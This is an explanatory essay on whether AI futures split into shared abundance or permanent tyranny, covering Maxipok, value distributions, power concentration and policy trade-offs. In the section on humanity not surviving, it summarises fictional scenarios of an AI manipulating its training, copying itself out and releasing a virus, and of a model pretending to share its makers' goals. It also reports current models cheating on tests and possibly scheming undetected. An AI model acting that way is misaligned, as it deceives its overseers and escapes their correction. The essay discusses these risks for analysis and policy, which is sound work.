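Even if countries did gather at two ends, we could not estimate the odds for the world as a whole from the number at each end. Uhlig and colleagues find that one country's long-run history can differ considerably from the average across countries. Switzerland was democratic throughout the period they studied, while Hungary moved through much of the range of political regimes. A single AI-driven world order would have only one history, and unlike Hungary in 1989, it would have no democratic neighbours to join.

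## Is the value of the future close to all or nothing?

Power could end up divided in many ways, but nearly every possible future might still be either about as good as the world could achieve or worth almost nothing. This is a claim about the value of possible futures, so evidence about coups or wages can't settle it. If it is true, people who want to improve the long-run future have little reason to try to make a middling future somewhat better.

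The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended a rule of this kind. In 2003 he argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". An existential catastrophe is either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. A worldwide totalitarian regime that never ended would therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if it killed nobody. Bostrom later proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

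Maxipok treats all OK outcomes alike. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper by MacAskill and Assadi, makes clear what this leaves out. Let P be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and V the average value of the future if we do avoid it. P₀ and V₀ describe the world without some action, and P₁ and V₁ describe it with the action. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action adds

(P₁ − P₀)·V₀ + P₁·(V₁ − V₀)

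The left-hand term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term, which Maxipok leaves out, is the benefit of improving futures in which no catastrophe occurs.

In the paper's main example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If V₀ is 1, removing the risk adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Following Maxipok would still mean choosing the government. Given the 5% loss, the government would be worth having only if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

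Beckstead (2013) made an earlier version of this objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepted that Bostrom had shown the importance of humanity's long-term potential, but argued that many actions besides reducing existential risk could affect it.

### When Maxipok would be right

Maxipok would be a good guide if nobody could do much to improve the futures that avoid catastrophe. Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi turn this remark into a precise claim, which they call Dichotomy. It holds that intelligent life from Earth will very likely make either almost no difference or a very large difference to the value of the universe, and that no action can move a future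 into the range between these extremes.

If Dichotomy is true and people can change the odds of catastrophe at all, the right-hand term of the formula is always small. Any action that is among the best overall will then also be among the best at reducing existential risk.

The possibility of a permanent dictatorship makes Dichotomy look doubtful at first. A dictator might want to do as much good as possible, or as much harm, or might mostly want personal luxury. The value of the resulting world could lie anywhere on the scale, although power would be equally concentrated in each case. So a defender of the two-outcome model can't simply appeal to Dichotomy and give shared abundance a value of one and tyranny a value of zero.

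### Would a decent society become an ideal one?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. A society that achieved even 1% of what was possible might go on to achieve 90%. This would be another basin of attraction, with civilisations drawn towards greater value rather than power.

Great wealth is one reason to expect this. Selfish spending brings rapidly diminishing returns, while spending on moral goals may not. Suppose a woman who spends x thousand dollars a year on herself and y thousand on doing good gets satisfaction of

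√x + 0.01y

She cares only slightly about doing good, so if her income is $1 million, she spends all of it on herself. But beyond $2.5 million, she gets more satisfaction from giving away an extra dollar than from spending it on herself. With an income of $1 billion, she spends 99.75% of it on doing good.

Billionaires don't behave like this yet. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may plan to give more later. Selfish desires can also be endless, such as wanting ever more copies of oneself or more galaxies than a rival. And someone who does spend everything on a moral goal may have the wrong goal, such as building temples to a god who doesn't exist.

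People's agreement that health and wealth are good is weak evidence that their values are converging, because health and wealth help with almost any goal. Once everyone has plenty of both, a person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks achievement matters will want very different worlds. *Convergence and Compromise* adds that moral reflection may not lead people to pursue the same goals. If there are objective moral truths, most people may find them so strange that they don't act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

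Superintelligent advisers would correct factual mistakes, which would resolve some moral disagreements, but they would not make a ruler want to hear their advice. A dictator who suspected that a good argument might change his mind could forbid his AI systems to tell him about it. Nevertheless, a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a very good future.

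### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

Dichotomy might also hold if excellent futures were easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, do almost anything they like without harming others, and share the Earth with thriving wildlife. Most of us would not give up a guarantee of this for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This suggests that value has an upper limit and that common-sense utopia is fairly near it. If most surviving civilisations reached common-sense utopia, nearly all futures would have a value close to either zero or the maximum.

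However, the limit would have to fall in a convenient range, low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it but high enough that today's world is still far below it. Suffering is a worse problem. Even if a second happy galaxy adds little to the first, a second galaxy of torture seems about as bad as the first. If badness has no limit, value can fall far below zero, and making a terrible future less terrible can matter more than anything else. Even a small chance of such a future could make human survival bad on average, which is not a conclusion Maxipok's supporters intend.

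MacAskill and Assadi also argue that an upper limit might make no practical difference. If the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity can change its total value only slightly, and a curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. This argument works only for some curves. Let x be the total wellbeing in the universe, and suppose its value is x/(1 + x). With no aliens, a human future containing 10 units of wellbeing is worth 1.8 times as much as one containing 1 unit. If aliens already have 1,000 units, the larger future adds 9.9 times as much value as the smaller one, so the limit has almost no effect. But if value is tanh(x), which the paper offers as an example, the larger future adds only about 1.3 times as much without the aliens and 1.2 times as much with them. The argument about aliens is therefore weaker than the one about suffering.

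### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Suppose there is some ideal use of matter and energy, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium". If pleasure were all that mattered, valorium might be whatever kind of computer produced the most pleasure per joule. A civilisation that filled space with valorium would achieve enormous value. If other likely uses produced less than a thousandth as much, a civilisation that chose one of them would achieve almost none of the value it could have, however content its people were.

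An argument that the value of the future is close to all or nothing has to be based on what future people are likely to make. Almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, but almost all of them are also not working cars, and General Motors still reliably makes cars.

The evidence is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. Most people also seem unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. All of this is weak evidence about minds that did not evolve, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

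### Futures divided between groups

Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different parts of the future. Suppose three groups hold 50%, 30% and 20% of all resources. Only the group with 30% aims at what is actually good, and the others produce very little value. If value is proportional to the resources used well, the future is worth about 0.3 on a scale where the best achievable is 1. Other shares could make it worth 0.1 or 0.8, so the value of the future need not be close to all or nothing.

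The figure could also differ from the group's share. If the largest group caused suffering that cancelled value equal to a tenth of what its resources could have produced, the total would fall to 0.25. Trade could raise the total. *Convergence and Compromise* describes one group that wants a common-sense utopia and another that wants as much wellbeing as possible in the whole universe. If the first group got the Milky Way and the second got all the other galaxies, each would have nearly everything it wanted.

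*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* also predicts a future of compromise. It suggests that alignment may be relatively easy, but that humanity probably would not then pursue extremely ambitious moral goals.

Dividing the future among very many groups could have the opposite effect. If there were 10,000 equal groups and each had an independent 30% chance of aiming at the good, the total would almost always be between 0.29 and 0.31. The possible futures would then form two clusters again, at zero and at about 0.3. But improving the moral views of people in general before the division, so that each group's chance rose to 35%, would raise the upper cluster to about 0.35, and Dichotomy rules out improvements like this.

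Improving middling futures can add a lot of value. Suppose half of all futures are worth 0.3, 30% are worthless and 20% are ideal, worth 1. Raising the middling futures from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.05 to the average. Moving three percentage points of probability from worthless to ideal adds only 0.03. Even that overstates the gain from following Maxipok, because a world that escapes catastrophe does not automatically become ideal. The average surviving future is worth 0.5, so preventing three points of catastrophe would normally add 0.015.

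In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives an example with numbers close to his own views. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and the future would then be 10% as good as it could be, raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk of not surviving. He recognises that improving futures in which humanity survives may be much harder than preventing catastrophes, and calls this the strongest argument against his position. The example compares the value of the two changes, but doesn't show which one a given amount of money or effort could bring about.

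### A weaker form of Dichotomy

Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, questioned whether Maxipok needs such a strong claim. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, notes that Bostrom called it a rule of thumb at best. Rules of thumb sometimes give wrong answers, so the test is whether people would do better with another rule. The world government example shows that Maxipok can fail, but not how to find better projects.

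Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy much more plausible. It concerns arrangements that people could lock in, with predictable effects on the long-run value of civilisation. On this view, most arrangements that lead away from the best futures leave less than 10% of the value otherwise possible, which would make them existential catastrophes in their own right. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

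Suppose there are ten bad ways to lock in the future, of which nine leave 5% of its value and one leaves 60%. Someone following Maxipok would work to prevent the nine and neglect only the tenth, which would remove much of the practical disagreement with people who reject Maxipok. She might campaign against a flawed world constitution for the same reasons they would, and only describe her work differently.

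This is a good defence of Maxipok as a rule of thumb, but it gives less support to the idea that value is all or nothing. Even if most permanent mistakes are disastrous, many futures could contain only small mistakes or be divided between groups. The 10% figure is also a judgement rather than a finding. It is easier to believe if the best uses of resources are far better than the rest, which nobody has established.

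Maxipok has a practical advantage when people disagree about values. The United States, China and Russia would probably find it easier to agree not to destroy the world than to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. A rule that gives slightly worse answers might still do more good if rivals can follow it together.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

MacAskill and Assadi argue that being unsure whether Dichotomy is true usually counts against it. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy a 50% chance of being true, in which case the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If it is false, she thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Her overall forecast then gives a 40% chance to values between 0.1 and 0.9, whereas under Dichotomy those values would have almost no chance.

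However, this assumes that the best future is worth the same whether or not Dichotomy is true. If it is worth 1,000 times as much when Dichotomy is true, everything she expects in the other case falls in the bottom thousandth of the combined scale. She then expects a 75% chance of a future worth almost nothing and a 25% chance of one near the top, so Dichotomy seems to hold after all.

MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. Someone who lets a theory dominate because it implies that the best futures are a thousand times better than ordinary ones should also consider theories that imply they are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better. Unless she finds each theory much less likely than the one before, the most extreme will always dominate her decisions. A method that gives most weight to whichever theory implies the largest differences in value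 is hard to accept. But philosophers have not agreed on a better way to compare value across moral theories, so this objection to Dichotomy is less secure than the one about divided resources.

### Measuring how binary value is

The words "close to all or nothing" cover a range of forecasts, and a beta distribution can make the differences precise. It describes a quantity between 0 and 1, here the value of the future as a fraction of the maximum. If the average is 0.5, the probability near each value v is proportional to

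v^(a−1) × (1 − v)^(a−1)

The number a sets the shape of the distribution. When a is 1, all values are equally likely. When a is below 1, values near the two ends are more likely than those in the middle, and as a approaches zero, the distribution approaches an equal chance of no value or the maximum value. When a is above 1, values near the middle are the most likely.

| a | Chance of a value between 0.1 and 0.9 |
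|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 59% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.8% |

Dichotomy requires a forecast something like the one in the top row. A forecaster whose a is 0.5 still has peaks at both ends, but she thinks a middling future is more likely than not. All five forecasts have the same average, so we can't tell from the average alone whether value is binary. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survived, would achieve less than 1% of its potential on average, and now thinks 5–10%. An average of 10% could mean a 10% chance of an ideal future and a 90% chance of one with no value, or that every future in which humanity survives is mediocre.

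A beta distribution can't represent negative values or separate peaks at 0, 0.3 and 1, like those in the earlier example. It also leaves out the other half of Dichotomy, the claim that nobody can change the distribution's shape.

### Why abundance may fall far short

Even a future that most people would call wonderful may achieve only a small part of the value that is possible. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, measures a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A guaranteed future is worth 0.5 if you would be indifferent between it and a coin toss that leads to either the best feasible future or extinction. The essay defines a "mostly great" future as one worth more than 0.5.

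Common-sense utopia could fail the test through mistakes its inhabitants would never notice. They might own vast numbers of conscious digital minds and treat them as ordinary software. They might fill the world with blissful machines when knowledge and friendship were what mattered, or the other way round. They might let whoever reached distant galaxies first keep them for ever, or leave the galaxies empty when flourishing people could have lived there. Greater wealth would not correct these mistakes, because nobody would object to them.

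*No Easy Eutopia* represents this by multiplying several factors together, so a very low score on one makes the total value low. In its example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average score is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average future is worth about 0.03. One in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more, and only about 1.5% are worth at least half that, 0.24.

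These futures are most common near zero value and become steadily rarer as value increases, so they do not form two clusters. If this model is right, most futures have almost no value and a small share are better, so "all or nothing" is the wrong description.

The result depends heavily on treating the factors as independent. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth a tiny fraction of the best. But a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably also handle the settlement of space better than most. If all five factors always had the same score, the average future would be worth 0.17 instead of 0.03. With a hundred factors, it would be worth about 0.01 if their scores were always the same, but less than one part in 10^30 if they were independent. The model gives us good reason to think that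 a single flaw can greatly reduce a future's value, but we can't use it to estimate how good a typical future would be.

Scale may matter even more. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value is proportional to the resources well used, an ideal civilisation that never left the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that most plausible theories of value are demanding in some way like this. Some theories that put an upper limit on value don't require a vast civilisation, but many of these require one almost free of suffering. If good and bad are totalled separately, with the same limit on each, a single star system of misery among 10^22 happy ones could keep a future from being mostly great.

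Few people would accept these demanding theories if they had to choose. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of the best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this seems fanatical, but they think the alternatives also have serious problems. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best need not be barren or joyless, since our own world might be worth that little even with all its suffering removed.

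On the most demanding theories of value, shared abundance on Earth and permanent tyranny on Earth would both have a value near zero, with little difference between them. On a theory where a good future requires only free and happy people, they would be almost as far apart in value as two futures can be. Dichotomy can therefore support the two-outcome model only if it is combined with the less demanding kind of theory, although the case for all-or-nothing value is often made with the most demanding ones.

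## Which outcomes does the model leave out, and does that change what to do?

People can live well under rulers they have no way to remove, and they can govern themselves and still be poor. How much people have and who makes the decisions are separate questions. Together they give four combinations, each with a historical example and a future that AI might bring:

| | Power is shared | Power is concentrated |
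|---|---|---|
| Most people live well | Norway today; the world of Amodei's first essay | Oman under Sultan Qaboos; Hadshar's rich public ruled by oligarchs |
| Most people are poor | India in the 1950s; a poor democracy that robot-run factories pass by | The Congo under Leopold II; mass starvation after automation |

The two-outcome model, as people usually describe it, covers the top-left and bottom-right cells. The most important omission is the top-right cell, which includes the country Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours. In that country, people get richer and elections continue, but a few oligarchs make the important decisions. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, with help from AI systems that favour the companies that built them.

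Hadshar still thinks this would be a bad result. A few rulers with similar backgrounds might abuse everyone else, and even generous rulers would probably choose a worse future than one reached through wide public debate. She also takes the bottom-right cell seriously, because rich countries already let people in poor countries starve when preventing it would cost very little.

Billions of people already live between the extremes. According to Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and just over 800 million live on less than $3 a day. Even if all of the very poor lived in those countries, about five billion other people there would lack a proper vote but not be destitute.

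Wealth and shared power tend to go together, but the link would have to be extremely strong to rule out both mixed outcomes: most people living well under concentrated power, and most people not living well although power is shared. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that most people will live well and a 50% chance that power will be shared. If the two were unrelated, she would have to give the mixed outcomes a combined 50%. Even with the strongest possible link, she would have to give a 10% chance to most people living well under concentrated power.

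The bottom-left cell, a permanent underclass in a democracy, may be the easiest outcome to escape. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that such an underclass could not last while the country stayed democratic, because the government would have to respond if AI hurt most voters. He adds that few politicians in either American party believe strongly in free markets, and that voters in both parties dislike AI. His argument applies only to countries with wealth to share, since voters in a poor democracy can't tax data centres on another continent.

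A society in the top-right cell would face no similar pressure to change. Rulers who could keep everyone comfortable at almost no cost would gain little by stopping, and comfortable people would have less reason to rebel.

### Could rule by a few turn out well?

Seth Herd's LessWrong essay *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) makes an unusually hopeful case for the right-hand column. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.) Herd argues that most people, including most powerful people, would rather see others do well than suffer. He thinks rulers have caused so much misery mainly because they needed other people's labour, feared losing power, or believed false reports. A Soviet regional chief, for example, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

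Someone with the world's only superintelligence would not need anyone's labour or have any rival to fear. They could get honest advice whenever they wanted, and making everyone rich would cost them almost nothing. Herd expects most people in this position to become kinder over the decades, and puts the chance of a good or very good result at 90–99%.

He would prefer that nobody build such a system until people have better plans. But he thinks one person with a superintelligence would be less dangerous than a great many people with AI that could invent new weapons or build stronger AI.

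Whether it is safer for one person or many to control advanced AI depends on whether defence can keep up with attack. Suppose each person who controls such an AI has an independent 5% chance of being willing to cause a catastrophe. With one ruler, the risk is 5%. With twenty people, any of whom could cause it alone, the risk rises to 64%. But if it took a majority of the twenty to overpower the rest, the risk would be only about 1 in 2 billion.

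Whether AI favors defenders or attackers may depend on the weapon. Barak expects it to favor defenders in cybersecurity. Cheap AI agents could install updates and watch for intruders at a hospital that can't afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons, because many people may already be able to get the materials and lack only the knowledge.

A commenter on Herd's essay called its evidence "wishful thinking". The commenter argued that ordinary wicked people won't hurt others if it requires a great sacrifice, but will do it for a small profit or a little fun, so removing the large rewards for cruelty would not protect anyone from a ruler who still enjoyed the small ones. Herd replied that profit would mean nothing to someone whose AI could outproduce everybody else, and that he had never called the arrangement safe.

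Leopold II of Belgium ruled two peoples at once, and he was far more brutal to the one he ruled unchecked. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament. In the Congo, which was his personal property until 1908, his agents killed and mutilated people to make them collect rubber. Herd blames this brutality on greed for rubber, and a ruler with superintelligent machines would not need forced labour to get it. But such a ruler might still want people's land for something else, or to fill it with new creatures he liked better.

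It is also doubtful that rulers would get honest advice from their AI. Herd accepts that they may order it to flatter them, and someone who can have any pleasure at once may never feel the need to ask it a difficult question.

The gamble could be a bad one even on Herd's own odds. If the chance of a terrible result is 10%, the gamble is worse than an empty future when that result is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. If the chance is 1%, it has to be more than 99 times as bad. People who think that extreme suffering outweighs almost any amount of happiness should refuse the gamble at either probability.

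Whether rulers would differ from one another matters more to the two-outcome model than whether Herd's percentages are right. Some rulers would probably be generous, others indifferent and a few monstrous, so extreme power concentration could lead to many different futures.

### When no human holds the power

Power can also shift to AI systems without becoming concentrated. Thousands of them might compete, bargain and check one another much as people do now, while humans have no say. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them, could end this way. The number of decision-makers alone would not distinguish this outcome from a healthy democracy.

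The model also leaves out the possibility that humanity does not survive. Barak compares two well-known stories about this. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training and copies itself onto outside computers. It then releases a virus so that desperate people will give it more computing power to find a cure, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. In *AI 2027*, each AI system helps build the next, until one that only pretends to share its makers' goals deliberately makes its successor disloyal to them too.

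Barak finds the second story much more realistic because it needs no sudden jump in ability, but he thinks it has become less likely. He writes that current models disobey instructions and cheat, but their failures stay close to the task. A model may find a dishonest way to pass a test, but it doesn't usually pretend to work on the test while pursuing an unrelated plan. If that continues, developers can use one AI to watch another without worrying that the two will conspire.

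More capable models might still develop secret plans of their own, as Barak admits. Testing for this will become harder as models better understand their situation, and some people think current models already scheme too well for anyone to notice.

Barak also expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink, not stay level, as AI systems help to build their successors. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of important tasks. After twenty generations, that rate would reach 38% if each generation multiplied it by 1.2, or fall to about 0.01% if each multiplied it by 0.8.

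This is another argument for two outcomes, in this case trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Like arguments about self-reinforcing power, it has the weakness that the process might level off partway. The fault rate might fall while faults are easy to find, then settle at a level where each round of fixes introduces as many new faults as it removes.

### Rivalry and accumulated failures

Governments often describe AI as a race that one side will win outright. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". Sinha objects that such language distorts people's understanding of AI and misdirects their concern. Describing AI as a race to be won also leaves out the possibility that nobody wins.

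Barak sorts the ways AI could go badly into five overlapping families:

- people use AI to cause a catastrophe, such as a pandemic
- misaligned AI disempowers people or harms them on a huge scale
- a few people take control of a democratic country, through wealth or by turning it authoritarian
- authoritarian countries gain power over democracies
- a "hot mess", in which many smaller failures add up

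The two-outcome model is mainly about the third family. Barak expects things to go well overall, but he thinks that if AI does turn out badly, the hot mess is the most likely way. He compares the hot mess to the First World War, in which no government intended a four-year global conflict.

His example starts with job losses that people blame on AI. Public anger slows the building of data centres, compute runs short, and companies reserve what they have for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the American government panics and withdraws all new models from general use, so only the laboratories and the security services have the best AI. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is strongly tempted to strike first.

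This exact story is very unlikely. If it had ten steps, each with a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. The family could still be quite likely, because it includes many other chains. But its definition is so broad that almost any disaster with several causes would count, so its high ranking is not very informative.

*The future of AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one organisation dominates or several compete. In the "Big AI" scenario, five American companies sell AI agents that can do several hours of office work with some guidance, and the United States restricts powerful open-weight models. The ending depends largely on Europe. In one, a European company builds a competitive model, and customers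 who dislike the American services can switch. In the other, Europe has no good alternative, so American companies threaten to leave unless it weakens its laws, and they begin to withdraw when it refuses.

Nobody seizes a government in either ending. In the worse one, the American economy grows about one percentage point faster, while unemployment rises and most of the gains go to shareholders, executives and people who work with AI. Power becomes seriously concentrated between allied democracies, but this falls far short of totalitarian rule.

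Another scenario, "Diplomacy", has an ending called "Licensed utopia", in which a global licensing system makes AI safe and widely beneficial but lets a few licensed companies corner the market. It is hard to classify this ending as either abundance or concentration of power. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought, so the number of endings that fall between the two is not evidence of how probable a mixed outcome is. But these endings show that quite ordinary decisions about competition and licensing could lead to one.

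### What if society changes slowly?

In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI companies run out of good training data and their agents keep failing at long tasks. Progress slows in 2026, investors lose interest, and by 2029 people use small, cheap models as everyday tools. The technical part already looks wrong, because by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

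Change could also be slow even if AI keeps improving. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, and finally people and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. In the world the essay describes, people stay in control of AI and spend more of their working time supervising it. AI would probably cause the kinds of harm that earlier technologies did, such as inequality.

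Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the latest defence of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but still think people and organisations will change much more slowly. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find safe ways to shorten them. They also distinguish tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, from open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers.

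Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Critics think this underestimates AI. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, so someone could accept that AI is heading towards automating its own development but doubt that this will happen within a few years or transform the world at once.

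*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says it is hard to find a middle ground between its view and that of *AI 2027*. If so, a person who can't decide between the two might have a forecast with two peaks, one for fast change and one for slow change. She couldn't infer from either peak whether the public would be rich or who would rule.

Slow adoption would also protect some institutions better than others. Regulation, professional standards and political opposition can delay AI in hospitals and law firms, but a dictator's police face few such obstacles. Even if AI takes decades to transform the economy, some governments could use it to tighten their control much sooner.

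### How the advice differs

If there is a threshold beyond which power can only become more concentrated, it matters most to avoid crossing it. Early action, such as a treaty that halts the most advanced AI development, may then be worthwhile even if it is expensive and hard to reverse. If power instead shifts by degrees and people can usually regain what they lose, it makes more sense to spread ownership, widen access to AI and strengthen oversight gradually, correcting mistakes along the way.

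Invented numbers can show how the choice depends on our beliefs:

| | Benefit if there is a threshold | Benefit if change is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Drastic action now | 50 | −10 |
| Steady reform | 5 | 15 |

The −10 covers the good uses of AI that people would lose and the chance that officials abuse their new powers. With these numbers, drastic action is better on average if the chance of a threshold is above about 36%. Someone who thinks a threshold is unlikely can still reasonably support drastic action if they expect the losses beyond it to be much larger.

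Another option is to find out more before deciding. Suppose the chance of a threshold is 50%, so drastic action now is worth 20 on average. A two-year study would settle whether the threshold exists, but the world might cross it in the meantime, after which nothing would help. If the risk of crossing it during the study is 10%, waiting is worth 30 on average. Acting at once is better only if that risk is above 50%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, to make reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy. They also warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

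Ordinary people face a similar choice. Narayanan observes that many people in Silicon Valley are trying to get rich before AI makes their skills worthless. If AI instead makes skilled people more productive, they will have missed an excellent time to learn. He recommends learning skills that complement AI. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously would be sensible to put some effort into making money and some into learning those skills.

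### Control or distribution?

Even if we knew that a threshold exists, we would not know which drastic action to take, because, as Barak points out, measures against one danger can make another worse. Fear of terrorism or uncontrollable AI is a reason for more control, such as limiting the best models to a few trusted organisations, while fear of power concentration is a reason for more distribution. A person who considers only abundance and tyranny will tend to favour distribution everywhere, and may overlook the risk that someone uses a freely available model to start a pandemic. A person who thinks only about beating a foreign dictator may accept less testing and more secrecy, which make it more likely that AI escapes human control or that a small group at home takes over.

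In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) describes a way to distribute superintelligence. Everyone first gets an AI assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. Developers then build a slightly better model, which must be too weak to defeat all the existing assistants together, and give it to everyone. They repeat this many times. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict it could not win.

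Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working. If it took ten equally risky, independent rounds and every round had to succeed, each would have a 63–79% chance of going well. So a plan can be dangerous even if it is made of small steps.

Gradual distribution would also need strong central enforcement. Countries would have to agree on how fast AI could improve, monitor the chips, and be able to shut down the data centres of anyone who broke the agreement. The policy can therefore depend on the kind of drastic action its supporters might hope to avoid. Dickens prefers a treaty to pause AI because it would need much the same enforcement.

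If the plan did work, it would create further dangers. Attack might be easier than defence, so one malicious person could do enormous damage. Superintelligent systems with different goals might fight wars, or threaten to torture people and then do it. Beings without an AI of their own would still have no protection. Dickens points out that nobody is going to give factory-farmed chickens superintelligent assistants, and conscious digital minds might be equally helpless.

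A pause has problems too. Barak notes that "pause" could mean anything from not training larger models to switching off existing ones. If companies could still sell their current models, they might compete even harder for customers until the pause ended. A pause could also protect today's leaders from newcomers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. Thorough inspections would give the inspectors power of their own. He still thinks a verifiable pause should remain an option.

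Barak would keep releasing advanced models to the public, with close monitoring. A North Korean agent who wants help with a weapon may not dare to ask an American model if he expects the company to notice the request and uncover his plan, whereas he loses nothing by asking if he expects only a refusal. Barak also argues that a model reliable enough for the armed forces should be reliable enough for a well-monitored public service. This argument is less convincing, because a public service has far more attackers, but he is right that fewer people would notice if a secret model failed.

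### Measures that make sense either way

Some measures would help whether or not there is a threshold. Forethought recommends that governments buy from several suppliers, set rules for their own use of advanced AI, and increase oversight of the leading AI projects. These measures would make a sudden coup harder, if one is possible, and would also keep governments from becoming too dependent on one company to regulate it if power shifts gradually.

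Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own. He warns that tax officials ordered to harass a president's opponents might refuse or tell the press, but AI systems in their place might do neither. He would use AI to inspect the government rather than rely on the AI's conscience, because a system that sees only secret documents may not be able to tell whether it is helping with a crime. An AI inspector could read far more files than a human, and an oversight body could let it see secret ones and erase its memory afterwards. Somebody would have to make sure the government had not chosen or altered the inspector.

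Better defences against terrorism would help in almost every future. Companies that make DNA to order could screen for dangerous sequences, and public health agencies could detect new viruses sooner and develop vaccines faster. Earlier detection and faster vaccines would also save lives in natural pandemics. These defences would weaken the case for restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which could help to keep power shared.

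Alignment research is useful in most of these futures, but not necessarily in all of them. It would make an AI takeover and accidental disasters less likely, but it would also give a would-be dictator more obedient AI soldiers. As developers make AI more reliable, they therefore also need to work on whom it should refuse to obey, and outsiders need to be able to check the result.

The gains from AI should also reach most people early. If power is close to a threshold, it is better to share ownership while voters can still insist on it. Even if it is not, sharing would reduce the anger and distrust that lead to the "hot mess" Barak describes. But the oligarchs Hadshar describes would willingly hand out money, so a government that wanted to prevent concentrated power would have to share control of the companies too.

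Emergency plans may be worth making even if nobody uses them. Governments could develop ways to verify a pause and to shut down a dangerous data centre while AI development continues. This would cost much less than an immediate halt and make a later one possible. Whoever could order a shutdown could misuse that power, so any agreement should require several countries to approve a shutdown and let the data centre restart unless they renewed their approval.
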